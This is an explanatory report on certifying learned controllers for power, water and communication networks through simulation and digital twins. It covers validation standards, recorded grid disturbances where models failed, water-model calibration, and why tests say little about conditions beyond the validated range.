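# Certifying AI controllers of critical infrastructure by simulation and digital twin

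## Learned controllers, digital twins and the proposal to certify by simulation

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and adjusts the system's equipment to keep it within limits. Power grids, water networks and communication networks contain thousands of controllers, and for most of their history engineers wrote their rules. In a learned controller, machine learning software instead fits the rule to data or simulated experience. Someone has to decide that such a controller is safe before it is used on a real network. Several laboratories and public bodies propose to base much of that decision on tests in a simulator, a program that computes how a physical system would respond to given conditions and actions. Many of them would use a digital twin, a simulator of one particular system that is kept up to date with live measurements.

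### What a controller does, and how training produces one

The voltage on a neighbourhood power line has to stay near its nominal value, commonly within about five percent, or appliances malfunction. It drops toward the far end of the line when customers draw power and rises when their solar panels feed power back. A utility can correct the voltage by changing the tap on a transformer (which alters the ratio of input to output voltage), switching in a capacitor, or having the inverters of solar and battery plants absorb or supply reactive power. Reactive power is the component of alternating-current power that shifts voltage but delivers no net energy. A conventional voltage controller follows a short rule, such as raising the tap one step after thirty seconds of low voltage at the transformer.

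Pump scheduling is a slower task. Pumps lift water into elevated tanks, and gravity carries it from there to customers. The controller chooses which pumps to run and when, so that no tank runs dry, pressure stays adequate and as much pumping as possible happens when electricity is cheap. The classic rule starts a pump when the water in the tank drops to a low mark and stops it when the water reaches a high one, whatever the price of electricity.

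In a communication network, the comparable job is routing. Data travels in packets, and a router at each junction picks the next link. Standard protocols give each link a fixed weight and send packets along the path with the lowest total, which can overload one link while a slightly longer path goes unused. A learned routing controller would shift traffic between paths as loads change.

Developers often train controllers for such tasks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error to raise a numerical score. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that takes actions in sequence, explores its environment and updates its strategy from feedback in the form of rewards. For the voltage problem, one round goes as follows. The simulator supplies a situation: voltages, tap positions, solar output. The controller, at first a neural network with random weights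 θ, picks an action, such as new reactive-power settings for the inverters. The simulator computes the resulting voltages and a reward r, which might be minus the energy lost in the wires, minus a large penalty for every customer outside the voltage limits. The training program then shifts the weights slightly, so that actions which earned more reward become more likely. Over perhaps hundreds of thousands of rounds it climbs toward weights that maximize the expected total reward

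J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where γ, a number just below one, makes later rewards count a little less. Then the developers freeze the weights and hand over the controller.

Developers start training in a simulator because a half-trained controller changes tap settings almost at random, and no utility would allow that on a live power line. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey of 22 studies, found that reinforcement learning was used especially often among the AI methods that developers train in twins, and described twins as a supporting technology for "safe, reliable, and reproducible experiments". Many of the cases involve communication networks. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes one in which researchers built a twin of a network from historical measurements and trained a controller inside it to manage "slices", virtual networks that share the same hardware.

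A learned controller consists of thousands or millions of numbers, which a reviewer cannot read like a program. The reviewer therefore has to judge the controller by its behaviour, and most of the recorded behaviour took place in the simulator. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's performance in the simulator and on the real system.

### What the simulators compute

Each type of grid simulator computes some phenomena and leaves out others, and a controller can fail a test only on phenomena that the simulator computes.

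A steady power flow calculation, also called load flow, takes a snapshot. Given what each generator supplies and each customer draws, it solves for the voltage V and phase angle θ at every bus (a junction of the network) so that power balances:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ).

Here Pᵢ is the net power entering the network at bus i, θᵢⱼ is the difference in voltage angle between buses i and j, and G and B describe the lines between them. A similar equation covers reactive power. Neither equation includes time, so the calculation is enough to choose tap settings for normal operation but cannot show whether the grid stays stable in the seconds after a lightning strike.

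Those seconds are the business of dynamic stability simulation. It steps forward a few milliseconds at a time and tracks, among much else, the rotor of each large generator:

M d²δ/dt² = Pₘ − Pₑ.

The angle δ of a rotor with inertia M accelerates when the turbine's mechanical power Pₘ exceeds the electrical power Pₑ that the grid draws. If the imbalance lasts too long, the generator falls out of step with the other generators. Engineers also call these programs RMS models, because they track only the root-mean-square size of the alternating wave, not its shape.

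Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation computes the wave itself, in steps of microseconds. According to *A Review of Digital Twin Technology* (Till, Black and Liu, 2023), RMS models used to be sufficient, but inverter-based resources (solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics) switch too fast for them, so EMT simulation has become necessary. Whether such a plant stays connected and keeps working through a brief voltage or frequency disturbance, which is called ride-through, can depend on events within a single cycle of the wave. A step of 50 microseconds instead of 5 milliseconds means a hundred times as many steps to compute, so engineers tend to limit EMT studies to smaller areas or shorter events.

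Water engineers commonly use EPANET, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency. It finds the flow Q in every pipe such that water balances at each junction and the pressure loss h along each pipe follows an empirical law. One common form is h = rQ^1.852, where r depends on the pipe's length, diameter and roughness. EPANET then updates the tank levels for the next time step and solves again. Because it assumes the flow is steady at each step, it leaves out the pressure wave caused by a pump trip, which engineers need a separate program to simulate.

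Packet-level network simulators such as ns-3 process a list of events, such as a packet arriving, joining a queue, leaving it, or being dropped because the queue is full. The simulation clock jumps from each event to the next. Delay and loss result from the simulated queueing. The computation required grows with the traffic, so researchers tend to use coarser models for large networks.

The choice of simulator therefore determines what a test can find. A voltage controller can pass a million power flow cases without being tested on a single oscillation, because power flow equations do not model oscillations.

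### What live data add

A digital twin is a simulator that takes its inputs from sensors instead of from numbers its user types in. On a grid, the usual method is state estimation, which control rooms have run for decades. It searches for the network state x whose predicted readings hᵢ(x) come closest to the actual readings zᵢ, by minimizing Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))²/σᵢ², so that noisy sensors (large σ) count for less. The result includes estimates for points that have no sensors. A test can then start from the network as it was five minutes ago, with a line that broke last night out of service, whereas a planning file would still show that line intact.

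People use the word "twin" loosely. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, follow a typology by Kritzinger and colleagues that classifies systems by how data flows. In a digital model, people enter the data by hand. A digital shadow takes in data automatically but has no assured control over the physical system. A digital twin takes in data automatically and also has that control. Liu and David add that many products labeled "twin" are really shadows. The looser usage does little harm in certification, because a twin used as a test bench doesn't need to control anything.

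The completeness of the twin matters more. When Till and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, they found few twins of large power systems. One covered 40,000 buses but computed only load flow. A testbed of the western North American grid ran a 181-bus model and could not run in step with the physical system. The most advanced example was a protection system whose developers had modelled four physical substations and were evaluating the system at each. Communication networks may be further along. In *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, 19 of the 22 studies reported a twin that both collected real-time data and exerted control, which the survey tentatively attributes to how digitalized that domain already was.

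Live readings from a calm afternoon set the starting point of a simulation, but they contain little information about how the same equipment would behave in a fault, because nothing that afternoon triggered that behaviour. Adding sensors does not remove this limit.

### Checking the model, and checking the device

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, while validation means checking that a model's predictions match measurements of the real system, for a stated use. A program can pass verification even if its equations use the wrong line impedances or include a generator that was retired last year. A model's validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared its predictions with measurements.

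A model's context of use also needs to be spelled out. This is the specific question the model is to answer and the weight its answer has in a decision. A power flow model that helps an operator compare two tap settings, with the operator free to ignore it, needs far less supporting evidence than the same model offered as proof that a controller may run alone all winter. Till and colleagues say the required accuracy depends on the phenomenon being simulated, with ordinary power flow the simplest to match and faults, load shedding and breaker switching much harder. They would validate each layer of a grid twin separately. Electrical values have to match the physical system, the communication layer has to show realistic delay and data loss, and the device controllers have to respond as the real ones do. The twin then has to be updated whenever the physical grid changes.

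*Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* suggests widening the validation domain by having a digital twin control its physical counterpart so that it produces data from outside the range in which the simulator is valid. This is attractive for a machine in a workshop, but on a grid in service it would mean experimenting on customers, which the twin was supposed to avoid.

A hardware-in-the-loop test is closer to field conditions than a pure simulation. Engineers connect the real control device to a simulated plant running in real time, so the device behaves as if it were in a substation. Till and colleagues report that engineers have used the method to check protective relays before deployment and to study new inverters and their controllers. It can expose a processor that is too slow, an incorrectly scaled input or a firmware bug. But the plant is still a model, with whatever errors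 that model has.

### Three meanings of "certify"

People who speak of certifying AI for infrastructure can mean any of three acts.

Legal approval is permission from a public authority that can forbid operation. For example, an aviation authority grants it by issuing a type certificate for a new aircraft.

In an independent assessment, an outside laboratory tests a product against a published standard and attests that it conforms. Solar inverter makers obtain these certificates for grid-connection standards. A certificate has legal force only where a law or a connection agreement requires it.

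Operator acceptance is a utility's decision to let a controller run, based on its own tests and on its own terms. This can happen in stages, perhaps starting with shadow mode, in which the controller receives live data and the utility records its outputs without acting on them. Later, the utility might allow closed-loop operation, in which the outputs act on the plant without a person approving each one. A fallback, either a simpler trusted controller or a human operator, would be ready to take over when set limits are breached.

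Apart from any legal requirements, what a simulation has to show depends on whether an operator, a laboratory or a public authority is relying on it. An operator who accepts a controller on thin evidence can watch it closely and switch it off. A laboratory needs a standard that fixes the scenarios, the pass mark and the quality of the simulator, or two laboratories will reach different results for the same controller. A public authority is accountable to people who did not choose to take the risk.

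### Who proposes the simulator as the gate

Simulation allows tests that would be unacceptable or impractical on a live system. Operators may not black out a city to test a controller, and a disturbance that occurs once in ten years would take a thousand years to supply a hundred trials. A simulator can run those trials in an afternoon and repeat them with a rival controller. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, makes this argument for buildings, where a calibrated twin provides controlled, repeatable conditions that an occupied building does not.

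Another argument is institutional. In *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility*, Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that many AI products for energy stall at technology readiness levels 4 to 6, on a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to a system proven in operation. They blame the lack of places to test under realistic conditions. Utilities will not try an unproven controller, so it stays unproven.

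In the United States the idea comes mainly from the national laboratories. NREL, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, or NLR), expects digital twins to evolve from running automated simulations into a "Trustworthy AI enabler" that offers verification and validation of AI-generated responses for power systems, or physics-aware synthetic data for training. *Digital Twin + AI*, a set of slides by Choi, Jain and Zhang, includes the same phrase next to "ride-through validation" on a list of future uses. One draft plan in the slides uses a twin of the transmission and distribution grid to both train and validate a grid AI model. This is efficient, but an error in the twin would affect both steps, so the validation could miss it.

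These plans concern advice more than control. The laboratory's main product of this kind is eGridGPT, which, according to NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), combines large language models with digital twin simulations and visual displays to give recommendations to grid operators. A person still decides whether to act on them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has published a plan that goes further, for defence against cyberattacks. Its twin would at first recommend actions to operators. Mark Buckner, who leads a power systems group there, expected that "eventually as the system is trusted and validated" AI could quarantine abnormal parts of the network automatically, which would be closed-loop control.

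The federal government has since funded AI for the grid through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up research with AI and supercomputers. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, a list of 26 goals that POWER Magazine dates to 12 February 2026, includes one for the grid. The grid goal names reinforcement learning among its techniques, covers both operations and planning, and aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve electricity cost and reliability by at least 10 percent. The grid page describes utilities as having the data but a low tolerance for risk. The department would provide computing and two test sites, at Idaho National Laboratory and NLR, to develop "validated, deployable AI solutions", though the page does not say what would count as validated.

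On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy selected the first 278 Genesis Mission projects, 168 of them led by universities, though its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) warns that selection does not commit it to funding them. The first-year total has since reached 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The grid awards pay for tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). Arizona State University received one of the July awards for an AI-accelerated scenario planning tool, ASU News reports in *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). In the programme's second phase, Brookhaven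 Lab leads a three-year, $14.2 million project on GridFM, an AI model of the grid that should simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours.

These last two projects do not set out to test controllers, but they are relevant to certification because running millions of rare cases requires the speed they gain by replacing the physics program with a learned approximation. That approximation then needs checking too. Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* reports a successful validation of GENCO, GridFM's neural solver, with a full year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus transmission network. This is better evidence than is available for most grid AI, but it covers only one network. IBM Research acknowledges that accuracy on entirely unseen grid layouts "remains an open challenge". It also cites the solver's low residuals, the amounts by which a predicted state violates the conservation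 of power. Residuals are a matter of verification, as the term is used above, because they measure how well the numbers satisfy the equations, not how well the equations fit the grid.

European projects refer to certification more openly. *Energy AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, an article on the European Commission's Futurium platform, lists three projects that the EU co-funds: EnerTEF, AI-EFFECT and EnergyGuard. All three are meant to take AI products that have passed laboratory tests and try them in conditions closer to real operation, with digital twins of the electricity grid among the main tools.

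EnergyGuard has the most explicit gate. Developers first work in a sandbox with twins of large electricity networks, microgrids, hydrogen systems and buildings, then move to an "Acceptance Environment", where a structured scoring framework helps assess trustworthiness. AI-EFFECT links laboratories in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal and, according to CORDIS's *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe's energy transition*, provides "risk and certification workflows". Its German site plans to compare AI with traditional engineering methods on the same congestion problems in a near-realistic model, which would be useful to any certifier. EnerTEF has 25 partners in ten countries, runs from November 2024 to October 2027 and promises "certification pathways" by its end, according to Enlit's *EnerTEF* (2025). Sarmas and colleagues describe its twins as active test instruments, tied to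 physical assets and to hardware-in-the-loop equipment. The project's three demonstrations are forecasting hydropower output, coordinating a distribution grid with small generators, and controlling energy use in municipal buildings. The hydropower case is weak evidence about controllers that could trip a breaker, because a bad forecast costs money but does not trip one.

These facilities come closest to independent assessment among the three meanings of "certify". Their own descriptions cite the EU's AI Act as a yardstick, but they do not name a body that would issue a certificate or specify how accurate a twin must be before its results count. Sarmas and colleagues observe that most energy twins remain in software, and that the gap between simulation and field validation hampers their use as full test environments in safety-critical applications. EnerTEF is their attempt to close that gap.

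### The inference under test

Together, the proposals rest on the argument that the controller is safe in service because it passed its tests in the model and the model is faithful where it matters.

Only the first premise gets stronger with more computing. Suppose that "safe" means keeping the network within set limits, and that the test scenarios occur in the same proportions as they would in service. A breach on the real system is then either one that the simulator also shows or one that it misses, so

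P(real breach) ≤ P(breach in simulator) + P(real breach that the simulator misses).

If N independent runs produce no breach, the first term on the right is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence, so three million clean runs push it under one in a million. The second term does not depend on N. If the model misses a real breach in one service situation out of a thousand, the bound stays at one in a thousand or higher, however many runs there are. The size of the second term depends on how the model compares with the real system in the conditions the controller will meet and under the actions it will take. Grid and water models have a mixed record in such comparisons.

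## How grid and water models have compared with recorded events

Measuring how often a simulator misses a real breach requires recordings of the real system, not more simulation. On power grids, the informative recordings come from disturbances, such as a lightning strike on a line or the sudden loss of a large customer. Engineers have compared their models with such recordings for decades.

### Replaying a recorded event

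Event playback is the most direct comparison for a single power plant or large customer. Suppose lightning strikes a line near a 200 MW solar plant. The voltage where the plant joins the grid falls to 70 percent of normal and recovers 80 milliseconds later, once breakers have isolated the line. A recorder there stores the voltage, the frequency, and the plant's real and reactive power output many times a second.

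An engineer then disconnects the plant's dynamic model from the simulated grid and connects it to an ideal source that follows the recorded voltage V(t) and frequency f(t) exactly. The engineer sets the model to the plant's output just before the strike, runs it, and plots the computed power P̂(t) over the measured power P(t). The computed output might dip with the voltage and return to 200 MW within half a second, while the measured output recovers only to 140 MW at first and takes five minutes to reach 200 MW. In that case, some of the inverters tripped, and the model either lacks the protection that tripped them or has the wrong threshold for it.

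A single number can express the difference, for instance the root-mean-square error over a recording of length T:

e = √( (1/T) ∫ (P̂(t) − P(t))² dt ).

An engineer can usually learn more from the shapes of the two curves than from e. A constant offset and a slowly growing oscillation can have the same e, but only the oscillation is a sign of instability.

Because the recording stands in for the grid, any mismatch must come from the plant model, its starting values or the recorder. Playback is therefore useful for finding errors in a model, but weaker as proof that the model is right. The voltage follows the recording, so errors in the plant's simulated output don't affect it, whereas on a real grid a plant's output changes the voltage. A good match also shows only that the model works for one input, and a new controller would expose the plant to voltages that nobody has recorded.

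Engineers check a model of a whole region by setting it to the grid's state before the disturbance, simulating the fault, and comparing the simulated frequencies, voltages and line flows with the measured ones. Because every plant and load model contributes to the result, errors can cancel, and a mismatch is much harder to trace to its source.

### The North American rule on validation

Comparing grid models with recorded events is compulsory in North America. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and these become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's standard MOD-033, *Steady-State and Dynamic System Model Validation*, requires the comparisons.

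The first version of the standard, MOD-033-1, requires planning coordinators, the organizations that run planning studies for each area, to compare their power flow models with the actual state of their part of the grid at least once every 24 months. On the same schedule, each coordinator must simulate a "dynamic local event" and compare the result with the recorded response. Closing a transmission line near a generating plant could count if it produced a measurable oscillation. Oscillations across large areas of the grid do not count, though a coordinator may use the local part of a larger disturbance. If 24 months pass without a local event, the coordinator waits for the next one.

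The coordinator also writes its own guideline for what counts as an unacceptable difference. NERC's examples for power flow are fairly tight: flows on 500 kV lines within 10 percent or 100 MW, whichever is larger, and voltages within 1 percent. NERC allows guidelines for dynamic events to be less precise. Its examples include plotting the simulated and measured curves on the same graph to see whether they look similar, and requiring the simulated rise time to be within 20 percent of the measured one.

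FERC originally directed that planners simulate actual events and modify any model whose output was not "within the accuracy required". NERC's drafters replied that validation "does not easily lend itself to Reliability Standards requirement language", and they let each coordinator set the required accuracy. In October 2023, FERC directed NERC in Order 901 to write new or revised standards for inverter-based resources, including standards on model validation, in stages through November 2026. The revision of MOD-033 is part of that work.

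A certifier learns little from a grid model's compliance with MOD-033-1. Compliance means that someone compared the model with recorded events, and perhaps judged the curves similar by eye. To know how good the model is, the certifier would need the curves and the coordinator's guideline.

### Disturbances that the models did not predict

On 10 August 1996, power oscillations between distant groups of generators grew until the grid of the western United States broke apart. When engineers simulated the same sequence of events with the standard planning models, the oscillations died away. The software had solved the equations correctly, but the models described a more stable grid than the real one. Engineers reproduced the breakup only after revising the models, including those of customer load.

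The recent record mostly concerns inverter-based resources, such as solar, wind and battery plants. NERC (2025) has analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which these plants cut their output unexpectedly. The reductions total nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. Typically, a fault occurs on a line, the protection clears it in a fraction of a second as designed, and plants that should have ridden through the voltage dip reduce their output or disconnect. NERC names poor modelling and poor study practices among the contributing causes. Where its investigators examined models of the affected plants, they found systematic errors, including in models the owners had submitted for studies required before grid connection.

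*EMT Training Combined Presentation Files* (2025) is a set of course slides on grid simulation from ESIG, an industry group that works on integrating renewable energy. One slide states that none of the affected facilities in the ten published reports had a model that accurately reflected its performance. The slide also lists four more events from 2024, totaling about 3,200 MW.

The 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas, is the clearest case of models failing to reproduce a recorded event. It involved about 1,700 MW of inverter-based plants. Alex Shattuck, then a senior engineer at NERC, wrote in *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* that none of the plants' models could recreate their ride-through. His statement covers both the "positive sequence" models, which are a type of RMS model, and the electromagnetic transient (EMT) models. If he is right about the EMT models, their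 finer time step did not help. An EMT model with a wrong trip threshold still computes the wrong behaviour, however fine its time step. ESIG's slides similarly state that EMT studies cannot close the gaps without an overhaul of how the industry approaches modelling.

These reports have a selection effect because NERC investigates disturbances in which something unexpected happened and has no reason to report on a plant that rode through a fault as its model predicted. The "none of the affected facilities" finding therefore applies only to plants that responded unexpectedly. Estimating the share of all plant models that are wrong requires a broader sample.

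### Settings in the field and settings in the model

In June 2024, NERC required owners of inverter-based plants to report the settings installed on their equipment. It then compared these reports with the models for 150 plants. For each setting, it had up to four values: the field value the owner reported, the value the owner entered as the model's, the value in the owner's model file, and the value in the interconnection-wide model. The interconnection-wide model combines the plant models for a whole synchronized grid, and planners base their studies on it.

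Some of the settings govern how a plant responds to frequency. When the grid has too much generation, its frequency rises above 60 Hz, and a plant with frequency response enabled lowers its output. It does nothing inside a small deadband around 60 Hz. Beyond the deadband, the change in output as a fraction of the plant's rating is roughly

ΔP = −K · Δf / 60,

where Δf is the frequency excess beyond the deadband in hertz and K is the "down-droop" gain. With K = 20, an excess of 0.1 Hz lowers output by about 3.3 percent of the rating. If the model has K = 20 and the plant in the field has K = 0, the simulated grid gets help in an emergency that the real grid will not get.

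Other settings determine the voltage at which the plant's electrical controller enters ride-through mode and changes the current it injects. If the real threshold is 90 percent of nominal voltage and the model's is 80 percent, a dip to 85 percent triggers the mode in the plant but not in the simulation.

| Setting | Field value matches interconnection-wide model | Owner's model file matches interconnection-wide model |
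|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% |
| Down-droop gain | 30% | 45% |
| Up-droop gain | 46% | 70% |
| Deadband below 60 Hz | 35% | 68% |
| Deadband above 60 Hz | 33% | 70% |
| Voltage for entering low-voltage ride-through | 27% | 69% |
| Voltage for entering high-voltage ride-through | 37% | 66% |

Planners usually know whether a plant responds to frequency, but they often have the wrong values for how strongly it responds and for the voltage at which it enters ride-through mode. The low-voltage thresholds that owners entered matched their own model files in 93 percent of cases, but those files matched the settings in the field in only 38 percent. Agreement between two versions of a model is a poor sign of accuracy because both can come from the same default values.

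The "field" values are what owners reported, and many owners filled in the form only with help from manufacturers or consultants, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the form. The match rate also doesn't measure the size of a mismatch, and a deadband that is off by a few thousandths of a hertz will rarely matter. Even so, NERC concluded from the mismatches that there is a significant breakdown in the models' ability to represent plants as built. NERC did not pick these plants because they had performed badly, so the sample also avoids the selection effect in the disturbance reports.

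NERC extended its deadline from September to November 2024 because so few owners had replied, and several major owners had trouble finding even basic plant controller settings. About two-thirds of the protection settings were tighter than the inverters' capability required, so a plant may disconnect in conditions that its hardware could survive. A model built from the manufacturer's data sheet would overstate how well such a plant rides through disturbances.

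Planners can also use an assumption about a plant in place of its actual settings. Before the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, the Spanish grid operator's planning calculations assumed that every generating unit met its voltage-control duties. In a digital twin with the same assumption, a learned voltage controller would receive more support from nearby plants than would be guaranteed in service.

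### Data centers as an unmodelled load

Grid models also have to represent customers. For most of the industry's history that meant motors, heaters and lights, whose collective response to a voltage dip engineers know reasonably well. Data centers respond differently because they contain uninterruptible power supplies (battery-backed units that keep the computers running when grid voltage drops), electronically driven cooling and backup generators. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* reports that this equipment can shed or restore demand during a brief disturbance faster than planning models may capture. A quick transfer to backup power keeps the data center running but removes a city's worth of demand from the grid within seconds.

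Planners know little about how most of these sites would behave during a disturbance. NERC asked grid companies about large loads in September 2025. It published a summary of the replies in March 2026, according to McCurry (2026), *Expert Panel on Large Load Tools and Efforts*, a set of NERC slides. The summary covered 33,282 MW of data center load in operation. Modelling tools could not predict how 25,504 MW of it, or 77 percent, would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's news report *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. The 77 percent figure did not come from playback, and it does not imply that the models for the other 23 percent are accurate. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* reports that NERC also found many companies had no specific procedures for large loads.

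In July 2024, roughly 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid after a fault on a 230 kV line. Planning studies did not predict large-load losses of this kind, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Another 230 kV fault led to a larger loss in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. Mark Henry, chief engineer at Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, puts that loss at roughly 3,000 MW in *Large Load Risk*. Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) gives a later figure of 3,800 MW. PJM, the regional grid operator, called the event the largest of its kind in its history. The frequency jumped across the entire Eastern Interconnection, the synchronized grid that covers most of the eastern half of the continent. Existing control systems brought it back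 to normal, though Henry notes that this took longer than usual.

If a learned voltage controller had trained and passed its tests on a conventional model of that area, neither the training nor the tests would have included this situation, because the model keeps the load connected after the fault clears. On the real grid, thousands of megawatts of load are lost and voltages tend to rise, so a controller that has learned to support the voltage after a fault could raise it further.

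In *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, NERC urged grid companies to collect the information they lacked. It said planners should obtain the settings of the power supplies, the thresholds at which protection disconnects the load, and the voltage and delay at which it reconnects. Before a data center enters service, the transmission owner should check the model against the facility as built and, where possible, test the site with and without load and raise and lower the voltage by 10 percent. A nearby fault can pull the voltage down much further, so NERC also wants fault recorders at these sites to supply data for playback. It said planners should review their studies when a site grows or changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, because an accurate model can go out of date even if the utility changes nothing.

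Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August 2026, but the actions themselves are not yet mandatory, and companies face no penalty for leaving them undone. According to Henry, NERC is due to file its first binding standards for such loads by the end of 2026 and a plan for further ones by 31 March 2027.

### How engineers calibrate water models

Water utilities face a version of the same problem, with slower physics and fewer sensors. The structure of a hydraulic model comes from maps and pump data. But no one can measure the inside of every buried pipe, and few utilities know the demand at each junction from hour to hour. Engineers estimate these values by calibration. They measure pressures at a number of points, flows at the pumps and levels in the tanks, then adjust pipe roughness and demand until the model agrees. In mathematical form, they look for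 the roughness values r and demands d that minimize

Σ wᵢ (Hᵢ(r, d) − Hᵢ,measured)²,

where Hᵢ is the pressure at gauge i and wᵢ is the weight given to that gauge. On an ordinary day, water moves so slowly through many pipes that the pressure loss is too small to measure well. Crews therefore open fire hydrants to raise the flow, and record how far the pressure drops nearby.

A town may have thousands of pipes and only a few dozen gauges, so many combinations of r and d fit the measurements about equally well. Engineers narrow the choice by assigning one roughness to all pipes of the same age and material, but more than one combination still fits. The pressure loss along a pipe is h = rQ^1.852, so a flow 10 percent higher than the engineer assumed raises the loss by about 19 percent. If the engineer keeps the assumed flow and raises r by 19 percent instead, the model matches the gauge reading.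 If firefighting then draws an extra flow of twice the assumed one through the same pipe, the model overstates the pressure loss by about 12 percent, even though it matched every reading from the ordinary day.

Missing facts about the network cause larger errors. A valve that a crew closed years ago and forgot to reopen will show as open on the map. A calibration program that can adjust only pipe roughness will then assign unrealistically high roughness to the surrounding pipes, because it has no other way to reproduce the low pressure.

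The best-known comparison of calibration methods is a 2010 contest called the Battle of the Water Calibration Networks, in which fourteen teams from universities, utilities and consulting firms calibrated a model of the same system. The organizers described calibration as neither unique nor straightforward, and said that its success depends on the modeller's experience and intuition as well as on the mathematics. Two competent teams can therefore give a certifier different "validated" twins of the same town. A pump controller might keep every tank within limits in one twin and drain a tank in the other. Testing the controller on several calibrated models that all fit the data would expose that disagreement, but not an error that the models share.

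### Where models predict well, and what tuning repairs

Models match recorded behaviour much more closely in slow, ordinary conditions. A power flow model has to satisfy the conservation of power, its main inputs come from meters, and operators compare its results with live measurements every day through state estimation. NERC's suggested tolerances for power flow would be unrealistic if model errors regularly exceeded them. Conventional generators are also easier to model accurately than inverters, because a large spinning machine obeys well-known physics, while an inverter's behaviour depends on software that varies by manufacturer and can change with an update. In water networks, tank levels over a normal day depend mostly on the volumes pumped and consumed, so errors in the roughness assumed for individual pipes have little effect on them. Simulation can therefore provide more credible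 evidence about a learned controller that schedules pumps or moves transformer taps every few minutes than about one that has to act during a fault.

Model errors do not always cause blackouts. Operators keep reserves and margins partly because they know their studies are imperfect, and in July 2026 the Eastern Interconnection absorbed a loss of more than 3,000 MW. But a controller trained to cut costs in simulation may learn to operate closer to the limits and so use up some of the margin that covers these errors.

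After a disturbance, engineers can often adjust the model to match the recording. Under MOD-033-1, a coordinator that achieves a match through reasonable changes to its own area's data should adopt those changes. If the mismatch came from a wrong setting, this corrects the underlying error with little effort. Shattuck argues that accurate models must start from records of the settings installed on site, and many of the mismatches in the 150-plant comparison would disappear if owners kept such records.

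Tuning a model's parameters cannot add a mechanism that the model lacks. If an inverter tripped because of a protection function that the model does not contain, no choice of parameters will reproduce the trip for the right reason. An engineer may still find values that make the model match that recording, but the model will then fail to match the next one.

The sequence of North American disturbances suggests that fixing one cause of unexpected generation losses does not do much to prevent others. In May 2018 NERC issued an alert about momentary cessation, in which inverters stop feeding current into the grid during a voltage dip and resume afterwards. Plant owners received guidance on adding this behaviour to their models. Yet about two-thirds of the unexpected losses in NERC's ten disturbances occurred in 2020 or later. Rapid growth in the number of solar plants explains part of this,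 and some owners may have ignored the guidance. But four years after the alert, the models of the Odessa plants still failed to reproduce how the plants behaved.

The fairest way to test a repaired model is on a second event. Engineers tune the model on one recording, fix every parameter, and predict the response to another disturbance before they look at the measurements. A match on the first recording may reflect only the tuning, so a close match on the second is better evidence that the model can predict. A certifier can ask for each plant's error e on recordings that were not used for tuning, along with the depth and duration of each voltage dip. The depths and durations define the validation domain and would show how far the controller's test scenarios go beyond it.

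## Why the models are least tested in extreme conditions

On a mild afternoon, a fixed rule and a learned controller will both keep the voltage within limits, though the learned controller may save some energy. Its decisions matter most in the few hours a year when a line has failed, demand is near its peak or voltages are swinging, because they can then prevent or cause a blackout. Engineers have few recordings from those hours. Most of the measurements they use to validate the models come from calm days or from disturbances that the grid absorbed without much trouble.

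The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability on the western North American grid, compared a simulation with recordings of a disturbance that pulled the frequency down to 59.72 Hz. The simulated system frequency matched the recordings "quite well", but the match was worse for individual generators. Automatic load shedding in the region generally starts at about 59.5 Hz, so the comparison did not test whether the model simulates load shedding correctly. WECC had rated the risk of poorly damped oscillations as "low" before another event that it used for validation.

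### What agreement inside the validation domain implies

Let x stand for a condition of the grid (its demand, voltages, lines in service and any fault), y(x) for the real response and m(x) for the model's. Successful validation supports the claim that |m(x) − y(x)| ≤ ε for conditions x in the validation domain D. It supports no claim about other conditions unless the engineer also assumes something about how the error grows. If the error can change by at most L for each unit of distance, then

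|m(x) − y(x)| ≤ ε + L · d(x, D),

where d(x, D) is the distance from x to the nearest validated condition.

This bound fails for a protective relay, because a relay switches at a threshold. Suppose a relay disconnects a real solar plant when the voltage exceeds 110 percent of nominal, but the model has the threshold at 115 percent. If no recording goes above 108 percent, the model can match every recording and still be wrong by the plant's entire output at 112 percent. No moderate value of L covers this jump, and it can't be detected from the recordings.

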